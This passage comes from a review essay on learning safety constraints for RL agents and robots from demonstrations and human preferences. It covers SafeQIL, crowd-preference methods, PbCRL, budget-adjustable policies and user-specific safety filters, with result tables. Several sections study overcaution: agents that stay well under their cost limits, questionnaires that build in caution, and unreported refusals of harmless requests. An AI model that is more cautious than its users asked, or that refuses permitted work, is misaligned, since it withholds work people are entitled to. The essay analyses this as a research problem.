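Some methods make this worse by judging whole runs. They estimate the probability φ that each step is safe, based on its resemblance to the demonstrations, and multiply these probabilities together. If every step of a 1,000-step run has a φ of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, so the run looks almost certainly unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that one unfamiliar step can make a run look unsafe. The opposite error is also possible, because a very high reward can outweigh doubts about the safety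 of an unfamiliar run.

The paper's own method, SafeQIL, evaluates each state separately. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent mostly gets the ordinary task reward. In other states, it mostly gets a penalty of log φ, which is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −2.3 when φ is 0.1. The method also limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar action, using a demonstrated action as the reference. The agent can still earn reward after a doubtful step if it returns to states that resemble the demonstrations.

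The researchers recorded people controlling simulated robots by keyboard, and gave each method 40 of these demonstrations per task. The agents could observe the reward but not the cost. The other methods were ICRL and VICRL, which infer a constraint from the demonstrations, and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrator. ICRL appears twice because the researchers tried it with two groups of settings. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

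| | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 / 0 | 24.28 / 0 | 14.11 / 0 | 7.46 / 0 |
| No safety mechanism (SAC) | 27.47 / 49 | 58.81 / 392 | 19.49 / 299 | 1.50 / 245 |
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34 | 27.06 / 29 | −3.81 / 70 | −0.62 / 57 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 63 | 26.29 / 5 | −14.12 / 35 | −9.05 / 56 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 45 | 11.89 / 34 | 0.14 / 98 | 0.76 / 88 |
| ICRL, first settings | 23.21 / 63 | 28.36 / 178 | 0.31 / 222 | 0.00 / 203 |
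| ICRL, second settings | −0.50 / 43 | 8.21 / 34 | −15.83 / 146 | 1.15 / 179 |

SafeQIL earned 19% of the unconstrained agent's reward on Goal and 46% on Circle, but its reward was below zero on the other two tasks. VICRL earned 45% on Circle and removed nearly all of the harm. On Goal it earned 80% but caused more harm than the unconstrained agent. SAC-GAIL earned between 1% and 51%.

The demonstrators' results suggest that these losses were largely avoidable. On Goal, the person SafeQIL learned from earned more than twice its reward and incurred no cost, while SafeQIL incurred some. On Push, the person earned five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent, which suggests that the agents also had trouble with the task itself.

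Every demonstrator had a cost of zero, so we can't tell from the recordings how much risk these people would have accepted for a faster run. On Goal, they earned only 41% of the unconstrained agent's reward, perhaps because they were careful or because a keyboard is a clumsy way to steer. Even demonstrations that reflect a person's usual level of risk can mislead, since the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

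### Many people, one shared rule

People who want a robot to go to different places may still agree on what it must not do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn this shared rule from people's preferences. They assume that each person scores a run by their own goals, such as a preferred destination, and subtracts the same penalty K for every unsafe step.

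If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. For a run of L steps, K is large enough if it exceeds 2L times the largest personal reward or penalty on any step. With 100 steps and personal rewards and penalties of at most 1, for example, any K above 200 is enough. Assuming a K this large settles the acceptable level of caution in advance, because no amount of progress on the task can make up for a single unsafe step. The assumption suits a rule such as "never drive into a person", but not a speed limit that people would willingly exceed for a moment.

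The simplest way to use such data is to learn one score from everybody's answers and add it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown show that this score ranks safe runs above unsafe ones, but also reflects the majority's goals. If most of the answers come from people who want a robot to move slowly, the robot will move slowly even when the new task calls for speed, which could be mistaken for caution if only speed is measured.

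One method learns a set of skills that match different people's preferences. A second policy then chooses among these skills to earn as much reward as possible in the new task. If every skill is safe, the combination should be safe too. The table shows averages over six simulated environments, with reward relative to an agent that knew the true safety rule and cost relative to an agent that ignored safety.

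| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Knows the safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Learns from answers about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| One score from mixed answers, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from mixed answers (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Most of the lost reward came from following the safety rule, which reduced reward from 1.46 to 1.00. Having to infer the rule from mixed answers reduced it by a further 0.07 or 0.08. The agent that learned from answers about safety alone did at least as well as the one that knew the rule, which supports asking people about safety separately when possible.

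When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, while the single-score method got worse by at least 0.1. Random errors in the answers made the skill-based agents less safe but hardly affected their task performance, so misreading people can lead to harm as well as needless caution.

Lin and Brown's method still requires the designer to choose a caution setting, a weight that keeps the agent close to the skills most typical of the crowd. A larger weight made the agents safer but less productive, although changing it affected the results much less than changing the weight in the single-score method did.

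### Answers from people and answers from a program

In the robot experiments with PbCRL and with crowd preferences, a program answered the questions instead of people, using the true costs or rewards. Researchers often do this because it is cheap and makes results easy to repeat. The answers therefore followed a fixed rule that the method was designed to recover. These experiments show that the methods can find a known limit, but they do not show whether people have a stable one.

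PbCRL used 20,000 of these computed answers per task. At about 8 seconds per question, the time people took on similar questions in a later experiment, a person would need about 44 hours to answer that many. The recordings also came from an agent trained with the true cost, which is not available when people's limits are unknown.

People also make mistakes and disagree. When PbCRL's designers reversed some of the answers on Goal at random, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 with no errors to 36.8 with 10% errors and 82.8 with 30%. At 30%, the method did slightly worse than the standard model. The crowdworkers for Safe RLHF agreed about safety only 67% of the time. If their disagreements came entirely from independent mistakes, each of them would have been wrong about 21% of the time, so error rates between 10% and 30% are plausible. But some people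 may be consistently stricter than others, and reversing answers at random doesn't test for that.

A small test of PbCRL with a language model used human answers. On harmlessness, the model trained with PbCRL won 82.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while a Safe RLHF model won 76.5%. The paper does not report how often the PbCRL model refused harmless requests.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used real people's answers to train an agent to drive in a racing game. A neural network first learned to imitate the game from recordings. A user then drove in this imitation for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, to create examples of good and bad driving. The user then watched pairs of short clips and said whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, the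 user also said which was better.

A safe clip counted as fully preferable to an unsafe one, with a value of 1, whereas a preference between two safe clips had a value of 0.75. The car learned a reward function from these values and used it to plan its driving.

Answering the 500 questions took about 66 minutes, only 4 to 7 minutes longer than giving preferences without safety reasons. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with either of two versions that used preferences alone. Its average return was lower than theirs, significantly so against the version that let users call two clips equally good. It slowed down on bends where the other versions often slid off. On roads narrower or more sharply curved than those in training, it tried to stay on the tarmac even if it had to stop.

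Some of this caution came from the questionnaire rather than the user. If one clip was unsafe and the other safe, the program recorded a full preference for the safe one without asking. A user who would accept one wheel on the grass to save several seconds could not say so. If both clips were unsafe, the program recorded a tie, even if the car only touched the grass in one and left the road completely in the other. The researchers also chose the values 1 and 0.75, and found that a higher value for safety always led to less driving on the grass. They therefore decided how much reward to give up to avoid what the user had identified as unsafe.

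### Setting the limit after training

A designer can let users choose a limit after training instead of inferring one in advance. An ordinary agent would need retraining for each limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses a fixed set of recordings to train a single policy that works for any limit. The designer still has to supply the cost function.

The method first learns the lowest expected future cost that the agent can achieve after each action. The agent tracks a budget and, at each step, chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose lowest future cost fits within that budget. During training, each recorded step is paired with randomly chosen budgets, so the policy learns to act under both small and large ones.

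If actions always have the same result, the agent can simply subtract each cost from its budget. Chance makes this harder, because an unlucky agent may reach a state where even perfect behaviour costs more than it has left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget δ by

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after action a, V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state, and γ is the discount factor.

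Suppose the budget is 5 and γ is 1. An action costs 0.5 now and leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 4 or to one where it is 1. Q is then 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, which leaves 2 units to spare. Adding these 2 units to each state's lowest future cost gives a new budget of 6 in the first state and 3 in the second. These average 4.5, and adding the 0.5 already incurred gives the original 5. The paper proves that the expected total cost stays within the chosen limit, but a user who sets a limit of 5 may still have individual runs that cost more.

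Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method at three limits on each of 38 simulated tasks. The average cost in the three groups of tasks was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. The agents stayed within the limits on average, but the unused allowance suggests that some were more cautious than their users would have asked them to be. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that the method can be stricter than necessary when outcomes depend partly on chance. In a small grid world where they could calculate the best possible policy, this extra strictness reduced the reward only slightly.

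They also trained agents on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway. Their method succeeded in 88% of voyages, and its rate of close encounters was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the real ships. Another method had the lowest rate, 0.11, but failed on every voyage.

An adjustable policy would make it easier to find out how much caution people want. Users could try the same journey at several settings and experience the delays, which the surveys about self-driving cars did not allow. Their choices on different journeys would also narrow down how much reward they would give up for safety, as the second yard did for the robot's owner. An interface would need to show the expected delay and risk for each journey, because the same setting can have very different effects on different tasks. A setting of 20 was very restrictive on Push but made almost no difference in some of the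 running tasks.

### Preferences that change, and preferences nobody should follow

The level of caution a person accepts may change over time. *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) proposes a safety filter for each user that can change as trust grows. The paper's example is a robot arm that tosses objects to a person. The user watches recorded throws and labels them safe, risky or unsafe. A program learns a filter from these labels and uses it to restrict whatever controller does the task. When the user becomes more comfortable, they relabel some of the old recordings instead of making new ones. The program would mainly present throws near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where opinions are most likely to have changed.

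Prabhakar and Billard's proposal treats too much caution as a problem in its own right, because an overly cautious robot may frustrate people who tolerate more risk until they stop using it. They did not test the proposal. They also assume that people generally accept more risk with experience, though the evidence for this is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code approved more of its actions automatically, but participants in *Integrating Perceptions* felt about as safe after repeated encounters with a robot as they had at first.

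None of the experiments with learned constraints included users whose preferences changed. PbCRL would probably adapt slowly to such users, because it trains on up to 2,000 new answers together with 18,000 old ones. A designer could give recent answers more weight, but the agent would then also react more strongly to a passing mood or a single fright.

Growing trust may also be a poor guide to danger. If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting someone on each trip, about 90% of users will see no injury in their first 100 trips. Many of them may then relabel fast driving as safe, although the risk has not changed. The new labels would accurately reflect these users' comfort but not the robot's likelihood of hurting someone.

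A method can also correctly learn a preference that nobody should act on. Bıyık and Sadigh's program starts with no requirement to treat collisions as bad, so if a user keeps choosing clips in which the car saves time by hitting something, the program will learn that collisions hardly matter. That user may only be treating the simulator as a game, since nobody gets hurt in it. Even if the preference is sincere, the people a real car might hit have not agreed to it.

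Prabhakar and Billard's design offers some protection, because the personal filter works alongside the standard safety filters for the robot and the task. Relabelling can remove caution the user once asked for, but it can't override the standard filters. Somebody other than the user still has to decide how strict those filters should be.
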